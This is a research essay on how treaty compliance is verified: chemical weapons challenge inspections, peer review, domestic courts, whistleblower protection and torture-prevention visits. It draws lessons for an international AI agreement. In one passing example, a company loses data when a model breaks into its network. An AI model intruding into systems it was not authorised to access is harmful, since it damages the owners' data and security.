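The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a test of whether states accuse one another more readily when their own security is at risk. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, according to *Implementation and Compliance in International Law* (Burci, Chabert and colleagues, 2023). The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

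Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are, on paper, much stronger than anything in the UN human rights system, but no state has ever demanded one. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, several governments accused it of continuing to use chemical weapons but didn't request a challenge inspection. The treaty organisation relied instead on fact-finding missions to which Syria had agreed.

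This is discouraging for AI agreements. The danger that AI poses to other countries should give them a motive to act on violations, but so should the danger of nerve gas. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), published by Uppsala University, argues that states don't invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron, as Syria had in Russia. An accuser may also have to reveal how its spies learned about a site. And if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons have been moved, the accused government can claim that they cleared it.

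The right to demand an inspection at short notice may deter violations even if no government uses it. Some governments might have kept illegal stockpiles if they hadn't feared such an inspection, and the absence of demands doesn't rule that out. But the deterrent would weaken as governments noticed that even the most notorious case hadn't led to a demand.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. For a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new inspection organisation that would continuously monitor signs of computing activity, including power-grid data, chip exports and the use of cloud services. An anomaly could trigger an inspection without any government having to make an allegation.

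The International Atomic Energy Agency provides some precedent for inspecting countries without accusing them. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and doesn't need to suspect a country to visit. But routine visits to declared facilities are easier for a government to accept than a sudden demand to enter a site because a computer has flagged it. The proposal is based more on the failure of challenge inspections than on evidence that automatic ones work.

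False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres and one is conducting a prohibited training run. Each month, a monitoring system has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 2% chance of flagging each compliant one. It will flag about 20 compliant sites a month, so only about one inspection in 23 will find a violation. Governments would soon treat the alarms as a nuisance.

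The organisation could instead require two different warning signs before inspecting, such as unusual power use and unexplained chip purchases. If each sign is as reliable as the one above and the two are independent, innocent sites will trigger an inspection only about once every two and a half months, and about two-thirds of inspections will find a real violation. But the chance of catching the prohibited run in a given month falls from 90% to 81%.

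These numbers are invented, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of triggers to future work. Calibration would also be the main target for political pressure. Governments would argue about thresholds instead of accusations, which is an improvement because they would have to agree on the thresholds before anyone knew whose data centre would cross them. But a state that supplies its own power-grid data could falsify the reading meant to trigger an inspection. An automatic trigger also can't get inspectors into a site if the government refuses to admit them.

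### Peer review of pandemic preparedness

The World Health Organization has applied the UPR's format to a safety problem, epidemic preparedness. In its Universal Health and Preparedness Review, a government assesses its own readiness and then discusses the assessment with other governments. The WHO began with countries that volunteered, the first being the Central African Republic in 2021. By 2023 negotiators had included this review, or another form of peer review, in both versions of the relevant article in a draft pandemic agreement, according to Burci and colleagues.

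The WHO already had a self-assessment system, which critics faulted for lacking independent oversight and deferring to what governments said about themselves. Peer review adds questions from outsiders but still depends heavily on the government's account. Health inspectors need a state's explicit consent to visit.

The health review is too new, and too dependent on volunteers, to show whether peer review makes countries safer. Bad results would be more informative for AI than good ones. A health minister often has good reason to admit that the country lacks laboratories, because the admission may attract money and help. A government with a leading AI developer would gain much less by admitting that its safeguards were poor, and might help its rivals. Success in health might therefore not carry over to AI, but if peer review can't get candid answers about health systems, it is unlikely to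 get them about secret training runs.

### A peer review for AI

Governments make statements at the UN's global dialogue on AI governance and the series of AI summits, but neither requires them to explain at the next meeting what they did about their last statement. Peer review could add that requirement with little extra effort. Each government would report on its existing commitments, such as those in the Seoul declaration. The UN's scientific panel on AI could compile independent evidence, and outside researchers could submit their own. Other governments would then make recommendations under their own names, and the reviewed state would have to accept or refuse each one.

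Carraro's interviewees said that a useful recommendation is specific, has a deadline and takes account of what the country can do. "Publish by June the number of serious incidents that developers reported to your regulator last year" would meet that standard, unlike "Strengthen AI oversight", and anyone could check at the next review whether the government had published the number. Reviews would also have to take place at least once a year.

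The UPR evidence suggests that Britain or Japan would have more influence over the United States than China would, but would criticize it more gently. They might ask about children's use of chatbots and leave questions about military systems to China, which would make the military questions easy to dismiss. States that bought arms were slightly milder towards their suppliers, and countries that depend on American chips and models may be similarly mild. These predictions are inferred from evidence about human rights, and they could be wrong if an ally feared that an American model might endanger its own population.

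A boycott would damage an AI review more than it damages human rights review. The Universal Periodic Review can still cover 192 countries without the United States, but only a few countries have leading AI developers, so an AI review without the United States would miss much of its subject. The United States might be more willing to attend an AI review because it would want to hear China's answers, and it has less to gain from hearing about human rights in Latvia. Organisers could strengthen that motive by letting only states that submit to review question the others.

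The review should also go ahead when a state stays away, using the independent evidence and outside submissions. The Human Rights Council tends to postpone instead, which gives the absent government what it wants. EconoTimes reports that when the United States stayed away, campaign groups were left looking for another way to put their allegations on record.

Like self-reporting, peer review would work best for procedural duties and do little to verify a limit on training compute. Diplomats couldn't check a false figure any better than a committee could, and they might hesitate to call it a lie even if they had proof. The secretariat could help by adopting a milder form of the Uppsala trigger. If a country's power use or chip purchases didn't match its declared figures, the secretariat would automatically put the discrepancy on the agenda of that country's next review. The government would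 have to explain it in public, without any other state having to accuse it.

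## Courts, legislatures and campaigners inside the country

Foreign governments almost never file formal complaints when a state tortures its prisoners, partly because they have little at stake. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons argues that treaties work mainly through people with much more at stake, such as the prisoners, their families and their lawyers. They can use a ratified treaty against their own government whether or not UN monitors are paying attention.

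### From treaty to domestic politics

A treaty can sometimes lead to legal reform just by putting a subject on the government's agenda. A prime minister may privately favour abolishing the death penalty but never think it worth a fight. Staying silent is ambiguous when there is no proposal, but it looks like opposition once other states have negotiated a treaty on the subject. The treaty also gives legislators a single text to vote on, so reform is less likely to stall over competing drafts. Simmons expected this effect mainly where the government already sympathised with the treaty, and expected it to change laws more than police behaviour.

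If the government is unwilling, people can sue. In the Netherlands a ratified treaty overrides ordinary statutes, while in many common-law countries parliament must first turn the treaty into domestic law. Either way, litigants gain a rule that their government has accepted in writing. Simmons's main example is Israel, whose Supreme Court held that interrogation using "moderate physical pressure" contravened the Convention against Torture. Parliament could still authorise the practice, but the ruling made it embarrassing to do so openly. The sociologist Stanley Cohen observed that if it did, Israel would be "the only country in the world to legislate torture".

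Campaigners can also use a treaty without going to court. They can quote the government's promise and may gain allies by doing so, such as lawyers, opposition politicians and businesses that worry about the country's reputation abroad. These allies need not care much about the victims. The promise can also outlast the government that made it. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile ratified the torture convention, and later governments used the treaty to hold him accountable.

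### Motive and means

Simmons expects people to campaign when the value of winning, multiplied by their chance of winning, is high enough to justify the effort and danger. A treaty can raise both the value and the chance of winning. The table illustrates her argument with invented numbers.

| Type of state | Before ratification | After ratification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 10 × 2% = 0.20 | 12 × 2% = 0.24 | 0.04 |
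| Neither stable autocracy nor stable democracy | 6 × 40% = 2.40 | 7 × 50% = 3.50 | 1.10 |
| Stable democracy | 1 × 90% = 0.90 | 1 × 95% = 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the burden of campaigning is 3 points, only people in the middle row will start a campaign, and only after ratification. People in the autocracy have a strong motive but almost no chance of winning. People in the democracy would probably win, but they already have most of what they want.

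The argument applies best to political rights such as freedom from torture. Citizens of a stable democracy may still gain a lot from treaties in other areas. Simmons describes how women's groups in Japan used the UN convention on discrimination against women to press for better employment laws.

Simmons also expects a treaty to have less effect the more it threatens a government's hold on power. A ban on torture threatens some governments in this way, but few need to keep girls out of school to stay in power.

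### Results by treaty

Simmons tested these ideas on several treaties and found improvements after ratification in most of the areas she examined.

| Treaty | What improved | Where the effect was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Freedom of religious practice | Fair trials |
| The Covenant's death penalty protocol | Abolition of the death penalty | |
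| Convention on discrimination against women | Girls' education, women's employment, reproductive health care | Weaker in states with an official religion |
| Convention against Torture | Torture of detainees | The most stable democracies and autocracies |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Child labour, measles vaccination | Vaccination improved mainly in middle-income countries |
| Protocol on children in armed conflict | Military recruitment of children | Weaker for volunteers than for conscripts |

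The death penalty result is the least informative, because a government that has just decided to end executions has good reason to join a protocol that forbids them.

To deal with selection effects, Simmons used instrumental variables based on her findings about governments that ratify without meaning to comply and governments that would comply but don't ratify. A government is more likely to ratify when its neighbours have done so, and less likely when its constitution requires a large majority or its legal system would make the treaty burdensome to adopt. She tested whether the part of ratification explained by these factors was associated with better conduct. She also controlled for each country's permanent characteristics and for events that affected every country in the same year.

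The influence of neighbours is a questionable instrument for ratification. When several Latin American dictatorships fell in the 1980s, neighbours could have influenced a country both to ratify and to stop torturing. Ratification would then look effective even if it had done nothing, and controlling for worldwide events in each year wouldn't remove a regional trend.

Simmons describes her statistics as correlations, although she thinks the controls make a causal explanation more likely. In a separate article, *Civil Rights in International Law* (2009), she tested whether the Covenant helps most in countries with fleeting experience of democracy. Under very demanding models, the evidence on religious freedom and fair trials only "weakly supported" the idea. Her favourable results also conflict with those of Chilton and Posner, who allowed for trends over time.

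The evidence that ratification helps in unstable countries is therefore suggestive at best, but it is worth taking seriously because the case studies show people using the treaties as the theory describes. Still, a successful campaign in Japan can't explain an average across a hundred countries. *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement*, a critique on the website of the journal Humanity, also objects that Simmons mostly infers the processes in the theory from the statistics and adds a few narratives.

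### Simmons's reply to her critics

Some legal scholars asked why a treaty is needed when a government could change its own constitution. Swaine (2012) argued that domestic rules, like treaties, can set agendas, support lawsuits and give campaigners a cause. Joel Trachtman objected that a treaty is redundant for a state that intends to respect rights and irrelevant for one that doesn't.

Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, replied that redundancy is useful in law because people can defend the same right in more than one forum. With Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, she had also found that countries that ratified the Covenant went on to adopt constitutions closer to its text than their earlier ones, and that the change was larger than in countries that hadn't ratified. This fits her view that treaties influence constitutions, though a new government might ratify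 a treaty and write a liberal constitution for the same reasons.

She also tested whether a treaty changes what citizens expect. In surveys in the United States and Colombia, she asked whether the country should limit abusive interrogation even if this made intelligence harder to gather. A random half of the respondents also read that the torture convention outlawed the abuse and that their country had ratified it. This information raised the share answering "yes" from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia.

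The respondents were students, academics and people at international relations conferences, who probably care more about treaties than most voters do. The extra sentence told them both that the practice was illegal and that their own government had promised to avoid it, so the experiment can't show which of these changed their answers. It also can't show whether anyone would have protested.

Simmons was more critical of Hollyer and Rosendorff's argument that dictators sign the torture convention to frighten their opponents. She replied that if this were true, dictators would advertise their torture, but almost all of them deny it.

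### Strong courts and insecure leaders

Courts can enforce a treaty only if the government obeys them. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, treat whether to join the torture convention and whether to torture as a single decision. A leader who faces weak courts can join and still torture with few consequences, but one who expects judges to enforce the convention has to give up torture or stay out.

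By the same reasoning, effective courts might make some governments less willing to join a treaty. Membership would then be a poor guide to conduct, since a cautious state with strong courts might stay out of a treaty that a careless state had signed. With an AI treaty, the US government might hesitate over a clause that another government would sign readily, because American companies and campaigners sue often.

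Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter (2014) add the leader's job security as a factor. In their model, a treaty encourages people to protest and makes judges bolder. A secure leader can tolerate the protest but would rather avoid the lawsuits, so he represses less. A leader who might soon lose office fears the protest more than the lawsuits, so he keeps repressing. Their evidence from the torture convention matched the model. Joining reduced repression under secure leaders and had no effect under insecure ones.

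This is awkward for Simmons, because countries between autocracy and democracy often have insecure leaders. The two theories can both be right about a popular president in a young democracy, who may be safe in office while the country's institutions are still changing. But if the president is weak, Simmons expects protest to push the president towards compliance, whereas Conrad and Hencken Ritter expect the president to repress it.

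A government that believed it was losing an AI race might behave like the insecure leader. It would see a lawsuit over a skipped safety test as a small matter if it thought its survival depended on having the better model.

### What a court can prove

Eric Posner raised a different objection to Simmons's work, that states may be less likely to keep promises when outsiders can't easily measure compliance. Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) developed a similar idea about courts. Even an honest, independent judge needs admissible evidence, and some violations produce much more of it than others.

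Censorship and bans on protest can be easier to prove in court than torture. A newspaper editor whose paper the government has banned can show the court the order. Organisers of a forbidden march can show the refusal, and hundreds of people can testify that police blocked the road. A man whom police tortured in a cell may have no witnesses except the police, and he can't testify himself if they killed him. His bruises fade, and the defendant holds the custody records.

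Lupu studied the effects of the Covenant from 1981 to 2007 and found that it improved respect for freedoms of speech, assembly, association and religion. He found no comparable reduction in torture, killings, disappearances or political imprisonment, although the Covenant also prohibits them. He attributes the difference to how hard it is to produce evidence. Courts could restrain censorship and limits on assembly, which are easy to prove, but not torture and killings.

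For example, suppose that censorship and torture cases come before the same judge, under the same law and with the same punishment. An official gains 2 points from either violation, and a court defeat takes away 10. If victims can prove censorship 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 8 points and the official has good reason to stop. If they can prove torture only 10% of the time, the expected penalty is 1 point and the torture continues.

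Lupu's comparison has an advantage over most earlier studies because one treaty covers both sorts of violation, so the states, their joining dates and their courts are the same for each. A general eagerness to reform therefore can't easily explain why only some of their practices improved.

Two other explanations are possible. Governments may fight harder to keep the power to torture and kill than the power to close newspapers, although censorship also protects unpopular governments. The stricter monitoring that Fariss described could also have masked a fall in torture. It would have affected the record on censorship less, because censorship was never well hidden. The evidence that courts restrain visible violations is therefore stronger than the evidence that treaties do nothing about hidden ones.

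Hidden AI development would be even harder to prove than torture, which can leave visible injuries. If a company secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, or let staff use a dangerous model before testing it, the evidence would be computer logs, internal messages and the model itself, all of which the company controls. Unless a rule requires someone to create and keep evidence, even an excellent court will have nothing to examine. This is an inference from human rights research to AI, but it depends on how courts work rather than on anything specific to torture.

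### Victims as alarms

Somebody also has to notice a violation before it reaches court. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains why some treaties need little central monitoring. If a violation hurts people who can easily notice it, and their government shares their interest, the treaty's members can rely on those people to report it. For example, an exporter whose goods are stuck at a foreign border can tell that something is wrong without an inspector.

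In later work, Dai argues that whether such people can make a government comply depends on how many votes they command and how much they know about what the government is doing. A weak international body can therefore help by giving them information. *Why International Law?*, a chapter of Simmons's book, cites Dai's argument that democracy can make governments suffer consequences for violating even a weakly enforced agreement.

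Human rights violations meet only half of the first condition, because torture victims notice the violation but the government that should act on their complaint is the one that tortured them. They have to turn to campaign groups, journalists and UN committees, so shadow reports matter a great deal in periodic review.

AI violations can fail on both counts. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, no particular person has suffered. Suppose the decision exposed all eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected loss would be 8,000 lives, but no individual would know about the risk or have a good reason to spend years in court over it. Many courts would also turn away anyone who did sue, for lack of a specific injury.

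Some AI violations do have victims who would notice. A person harmed by a chatbot can complain, and so can a company that lost data when a model broke into its network. But these complaints come after the damage, and the most important clauses in an AI agreement would be those meant to prevent it. If a required test is skipped, the employees who should have run it are best placed to notice, but they are not victims in any ordinary sense.

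### Individual complaints to UN committees

Victims can complain to a UN treaty committee if their state has accepted the committee's complaint procedure, but they must normally try the available domestic remedies first. The committee considers written arguments from both sides and decides whether the state violated the treaty. It can recommend that the state release a prisoner, pay compensation or change a law.

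Repressive governments have an obvious reason to refuse, and Hathaway's data showed that they mostly did under the torture convention. Schoner (2020) finds no clear pattern among repressive states more generally. Some let individuals file complaints against them for violating civil and political rights, and others don't.

States seldom carry out the decisions in full. *From Judgment to Justice* (2010), a study by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, put compliance with the Human Rights Committee's decisions at about 12%. A decision that isn't carried out can still be useful, because a prisoner's lawyer can cite it in a later case and a legislature may change the law years afterwards. But the 12% figure may overstate the committee's influence, since some of the states that complied might have released the prisoner anyway.

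The procedure would be hard to copy for AI because it is open only to people who claim to be victims. An AI agreement could instead let employees file complaints without having to show that anyone had harmed them. The reviewing body would need to hide their names from the company and possibly from their own government. It would also have to decide within weeks, because a decision two years after a training run would have little practical effect.

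### Making hidden violations easier to prove

A legislature can make some hidden conduct provable by requiring records of it. Suppose a secret training run carries a $100 million fine, but a prosecutor has only a 1% chance of proving it happened. The expected fine is $1 million, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense. If the law also requires a complete log of the company's chip use, signed by a named executive, and imposes the same fine when the log is missing, a prosecutor can almost always prove that violation.

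The company must then report the run, accept the fine or forge the log. Forging the log requires several people to lie, and any of them may later reveal it. Procedural duties are therefore useful even though a safety plan or a signed test result may do little to make a model safer, because they give a court a specific record to compare with the company's conduct.

Investigators also need the power to demand records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over documents and can question their staff under oath. In 2026 it made demands of Anthropic and OpenAI. No treaty committee has such power over a state, and most of the outside reviewers who have seen inside AI companies were invited.

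The FTC can act against practices that are unfair or deceive consumers. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. Simmons describes something similar with treaties, where others use a promise made for appearances against the government that made it. The FTC's power may also lead companies to promise less, since a company that has said nothing about its internal training runs hasn't misled anyone about them.

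American states have sued AI companies too, often over harm that chatbots allegedly did to users, including children. These suits fit the theories of Lupu and Dai fairly well, because the victims are identifiable, their families want answers, and the conversations survive as evidence. The suits don't show that American courts could also police secret development, which leaves no victim or transcript.

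### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can supply some of the missing evidence if reporting it isn't too risky for them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who reports through it what has happened since the report.

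The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who schedules work on the chips might be the first to notice a secret training run but could fall outside that group, as could a contractor who maintains the data centre. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct more generally. An AI agreement should cover anyone who works on the chips or the models, including contractors, and make it lawful for them to report a breach.

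The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, which is closer to what an agreement would need.

None of these laws provides for sharing information with another government. A whistleblower in California can report to American officials, who may decide to keep the report secret for national security reasons. If the US government were running the secret project, those officials might be working for the violator, like a police officer who records a complaint about police torture. An agreement could require each party to forward serious reports to an international body within a few days. Parties would resist this, and a government that wanted to hide a project could classify it before anyone complained.

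### Comparable powers in China

China's regulators can also demand a good deal of evidence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to cooperate with official inspections and to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Users may report violations to the authorities. But the measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal development that would matter most to an agreement.

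In China, the nearest equivalent to a lawsuit by an American state is a public-interest lawsuit by prosecutors. The Personal Information Protection Law (2021) lets them sue companies that mishandle the data of many people. In guidance issued in 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Neither the law nor the guidance is specific to advanced AI.

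Prosecutors, courts and regulators in China all answer to the Communist Party, so these powers work best against companies that have displeased the government and are much less useful when it approves of the violation. An engineer who revealed a secret project that officials had authorised could face prosecution for leaking state secrets. In Simmons's terms, China is a stable autocracy, where she expects a politically sensitive treaty to have little effect through courts or campaigns.

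Treaties can still influence Chinese law on subjects that threaten the government less. Simmons cites work by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who traced parts of China's law on women's rights to the UN convention. In Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, indigenous women used the same convention to challenge rules that kept them from inheriting property. They did much better once they presented the problem as discrimination rather than a family quarrel. Chinese regulators might adopt an agreed format for incident reports fairly easily, because it would help them supervise companies. A limit on the training compute of a favoured national laboratory would be harder to adopt.

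An agreement that relied on domestic enforcement would bind the United States more tightly than China. American campaigners could sue, state officials could investigate and employees could talk to newspapers, while the Chinese government could prevent most of this in China. American negotiators would notice the imbalance, and the United States might refuse to ratify. The negotiators could reasonably accept domestic enforcement for procedural duties, where a Chinese violation would do the United States little harm, but they would want evidence from outside China's legal system before accepting a limit on training compute.

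## Inspection visits to places of detention

Inspectors who enter a country's prisons and police stations can gather evidence that its courts and officials don't control. Two treaties give international inspectors a standing right to enter. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which the UN adopted in 2002, had 94 parties by October 2025. An older European convention covers every member of the Council of Europe.

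### Access under the Optional Protocol

A government that joins the protocol agrees in advance to admit the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a UN body of 25 independent experts. The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), lets the experts visit any place where the authorities hold people or may be holding them, including private institutions that detain people with official consent or acquiescence. If the police keep prisoners in a warehouse that appears on no official list, the experts have a right to enter it.

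The Subcommittee drew up its first programme of visits by lot, and it tells each government when it is coming. The inspectors then choose which places to see and whom to interview, so the government may know the week of the visit but not which places they will inspect. The government can object to a particular outside expert on the team, and the Subcommittee then proposes another.

Inside, the inspectors can read records and talk to prisoners with no guard present. Officials may not punish anyone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". Without that phrase, a prison governor could accuse a prisoner of lying and punish him for it.

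A government can keep inspectors out of a particular place only for urgent reasons that temporarily prevent a visit, such as a riot there. Declaring a state of emergency isn't enough. But national defence is a permitted reason, and an AI laboratory that works for an army would readily cite it.

The Subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence and publishes it only if the government asks. But if the government releases part of the report, the Subcommittee may publish all of it, which discourages ministers from releasing only the flattering pages. If a government refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, the Subcommittee can ask the Committee against Torture to publish the report or make a public statement.

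Within a year, each party must also set up its own independent inspectorate, which the protocol calls a national preventive mechanism. The inspectorate has much the same rights of access as the UN inspectors, and the article that grants those rights contains no exception for national defence. A party may postpone either the UN visits or the national inspectorate for three years, and the Committee against Torture can add two more.

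A national inspectorate can supply evidence that victims would struggle to produce themselves. *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates* (Heintze, 2025) describes the case of Peter Roth, whom guards at a German prison repeatedly strip-searched before and after visits. Roth gave the European Court of Human Rights a report in which Germany's inspectorate had criticised random strip searches at his prison. In 2020 the court awarded him €12,000.

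### The European committee

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) can visit any place of detention at any time in the states that belong to its convention, according to *Human Rights Imprisoned*, a study of how institutions break the committee's rules. The CPT's *29th General Report* says the committee has interviewed tens of thousands of detainees in private. Like the UN Subcommittee, the CPT normally needs a government's permission to publish a report.

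European inspectors visit states far more often than the UN Subcommittee does. They made a record 22 country visits in 2025 and saw 74 prisons and 69 police stations, according to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions*. Chang (2018), in *Another Empty Promise?*, counted 62 visits by the UN Subcommittee in its first ten years of visiting. At those rates, a European state can expect a visit about every two years, compared with about every fourteen years for each of the 87 states then in the UN protocol. As of January 2018, more than half of those 87 states had never been visited.

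The CPT can also make a public statement about an uncooperative state by a two-thirds vote of its members, without asking another committee. It treats this as a last resort, after letters and talks with ministers have failed. The CPT's *Public statements* lists eleven between 1992 and 2024, with four about Russia, two each about Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each about Azerbaijan, Belgium and Greece.

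### Evidence that visits reduce torture

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley made the most thorough attempt to find out whether visits work. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), a campaign group that promotes detention monitoring, commissioned the research. Their book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014 and, according to the APT's *Yes, torture prevention works*, more than 60 preventive measures.

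Carver and Handley explained on the website International Law Observer that they rejected the existing torture scores because they found too many false changes in them. They built their own score for each country, combining how often, how widely and how severely torture occurred, and checked the annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews. Researchers who look back with several sources can correct some of what monitors missed at the time, but this doesn't remove the measurement problem that Fariss identified.

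The researchers sorted preventive measures into four groups and scored law and practice separately. Detention practices, such as letting detainees see a lawyer and notifying their families, had the strongest association with less torture. Prosecution of torturers and independent monitoring also appeared to help, though less. Complaints bodies such as ombudsmen had no detectable preventive effect. Training was associated with improvement in all four areas.

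Lawyers might prevent more torture than inspectors because they can reach more detainees. If a police station arrests 3,000 people a year and holds each for a day, inspectors who come on two days will overlap with about 16 of them, whereas a rule that every detainee must see a lawyer covers all 3,000. But police may ignore that rule unless somebody checks, and inspectors can read the custody register to see how many of the other 2,984 got a lawyer.

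The study may miss this kind of indirect benefit. Petersen objects in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that Carver and Handley calculated how each measure correlated with torture but did not analyse how the measures affected one another. Carver has since said that the study probably underestimates the indirect effect of monitoring, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works, but only with the right ingredients*.

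Other weaknesses could make monitoring look more effective than it is. Governments that admit inspectors may already have decided to stop torture. APT's *Does torture prevention work?* reports that torture fell in all 16 countries, so any measure that spread over those decades could seem to have helped. The sponsor's interest is less of a concern, because a group that promotes monitoring is unlikely to have chosen a result that ranked monitoring below access to lawyers.

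The study did not test the Optional Protocol. Only two of the 16 countries had a working national preventive mechanism, and only for part of the period. The study offers moderate evidence that independent visits reduce torture, but almost no evidence about whether the Optional Protocol does.

### Selection under the protocol

Chang's dissertation used data on 152 countries to test which states join the protocol. A country's record of killings, torture and political imprisonment had no detectable effect on whether it joined, even though torturing governments had mostly avoided the optional complaint clauses. Countries were more likely to join if their neighbours had, and less likely if they had a common-law legal system.

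Chang's explanation is that the protocol burdens abusive governments less than it appears to, because they can keep the reports secret. Abusive governments may also have held back earlier, by not accepting the torture convention's optional duties. Countries that had committed themselves more fully to the convention were much more likely to join the protocol, and Chang's model held that commitment constant. Any resulting difference in joining would therefore appear in the model as an effect of weak commitment rather than of abuse.

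This finding is about joining, so it can't show whether visits change conduct. Heintze has collected 718 annual reports by national inspectorates in 74 countries and plans to measure how often each inspectorate makes visits and what obstacles it meets. The design includes human rights scores from before each government joined, which should help separate governments that already respected human rights from those that did not. The October 2025 working paper has no results yet, and it is mainly about why governments create strong or weak inspectorates.

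*Human Rights Imprisoned* avoids part of the selection problem by studying institutions within the European system, which every Council of Europe member has joined. The organisation therefore has no non-members of the system to use as a comparison, and the study is presented as a starting point for further research. A better test might use the Subcommittee's lottery, like the one that set the order of UPR reviews, to compare states visited early with those still waiting. With so few visits each year, this test could detect only a large effect.

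### Refused entry

Governments seldom turn away the UN inspectors. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia's credibility on human rights at risk* reports that the Subcommittee made more than 80 visits in its first 15 years and suspended four of them partway through.

| Country | Suspended | Obstruction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | September 2014 | No entry to several places of detention | Completed months later |
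| Ukraine | May 2016 | No entry to places where the security service had allegedly tortured people | Completed months later |
| Rwanda | October 2017 | Obstruction of private interviews | Terminated |
| Australia | October 2022 | No full access in New South Wales and Queensland | Terminated in February 2023 |

Inspectors in Rwanda could enter places of detention, but many of the detainees they managed to interview feared reprisals. Access to every cell is of little use if inspectors can't get honest answers.

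Australia differs from the others in this group because its national government supported the visit. New South Wales, which runs its own prisons, refused to let the delegation in without the state's prior consent. The head of the delegation called this "a clear breach", and Australia's attorney-general said the refusal was disappointing, according to JURIST's *UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspends review of Australia prisons* (2022). The protocol applies to every part of a federal state without exception, but that clause didn't get the delegation into the prisons. The Subcommittee ended the visit after Australia failed to guarantee unrestricted access within a reasonable time, as the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services' *NPM Joint statement* (2024) explains.

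Azerbaijan later refused the European inspectors outright. In 2023, after two decades of reporting violence by the country's police, the CPT opened the procedure that can lead to a public statement. The government agreed to talks in Baku in January 2024. It cancelled them four days beforehand, just after the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had voted to exclude its delegation. The CPT then announced a visit for 11 June. On 7 June Azerbaijan replied that it would allow no access to cells, no private interviews and no meetings with ministers.

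The CPT responded in July 2024 with its *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* and published, without the government's consent, its report on a 2022 visit. Inspectors returned from 22 September to 3 October 2025, and further talks took place in Baku in April 2026. The statement may have helped, but Azerbaijan also wanted to repair its relations with the parliamentary assembly. JAMnews' *Council of Europe's Committee Against Torture arrives in Baku*, an opinion article, calls the visit a tactical attempt to ease international pressure. The CPT adopted its report on the 2025 visit in March 2026, but its announcements up to mid-November don't mention publication.

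### Secrecy in exchange for access

Defenders of confidentiality argue that governments let inspectors in because they expect to receive unfavorable findings in private. Officials can then fix a problem without admitting it to their opponents. Chang's finding that abusive governments join the protocol as readily as others fits this argument, since those governments might have stayed out if every report were public.

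Critics reply that campaigners, judges and foreign governments cannot use a secret report. By the end of 2017, the UN Subcommittee had sent governments 73 reports. Governments had released 49% of them, and had answered 42% of the reports due for a reply. Countries with better human rights records and more democratic governments were more likely to publish, so the published reports are too favourable a sample for judging the world's prisons.

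Russia's record supports both sides. It admitted the European inspectors 30 times between 1998 and 2021, and a public system of inspection probably would not have got into Russian prisons so often. But Russia released only four of the reports (Council of Europe, 2025). Its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 November 2026. Because it had never joined the UN protocol, it now owes the UN only periodic reports on torture (JURIST, *Russia withdraws from European Convention for the Prevention of Torture*). In explaining the withdrawal, Russian officials complained that they had been unable to elect a member to the committee since 2023; they did not cite publicity as a reason.

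Azerbaijan shows more directly what private criticism can achieve. In December 2022 the inspectors found major improvements in two prisons since their previous visit in 2020, even though the government had published neither report. Under the same secrecy, they found virtually no progress among the police. Confidential advice seems to have worked where the officials in charge were willing to take it.

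Whether confidential inspections achieve more than public ones depends on how many more prisons they let inspectors enter. If confidential inspectors can enter ten prisons and get 20% of them to reform, two prisons reform. If public inspectors can enter only four, they need to get more than half of those to reform to do better. Nobody has good estimates of how many real prisons each kind of inspector could enter or what share would reform.

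Publication can also come too late to put pressure on anyone. Türkiye told the UN Committee against Torture that it had published 27 of 31 European reports. But the report on a 2018 visit to its psychiatric hospitals came out only in October 2026, by which time some of the patients and many of the staff had presumably left.

### Access rules for AI sites

An AI agreement could apply many of the protocol's access rules to data centres and laboratories. Any prediction about whether they would work there is an inference from prisons. Their success would depend heavily on whether the people inside have relevant information and a reason to share it with inspectors.

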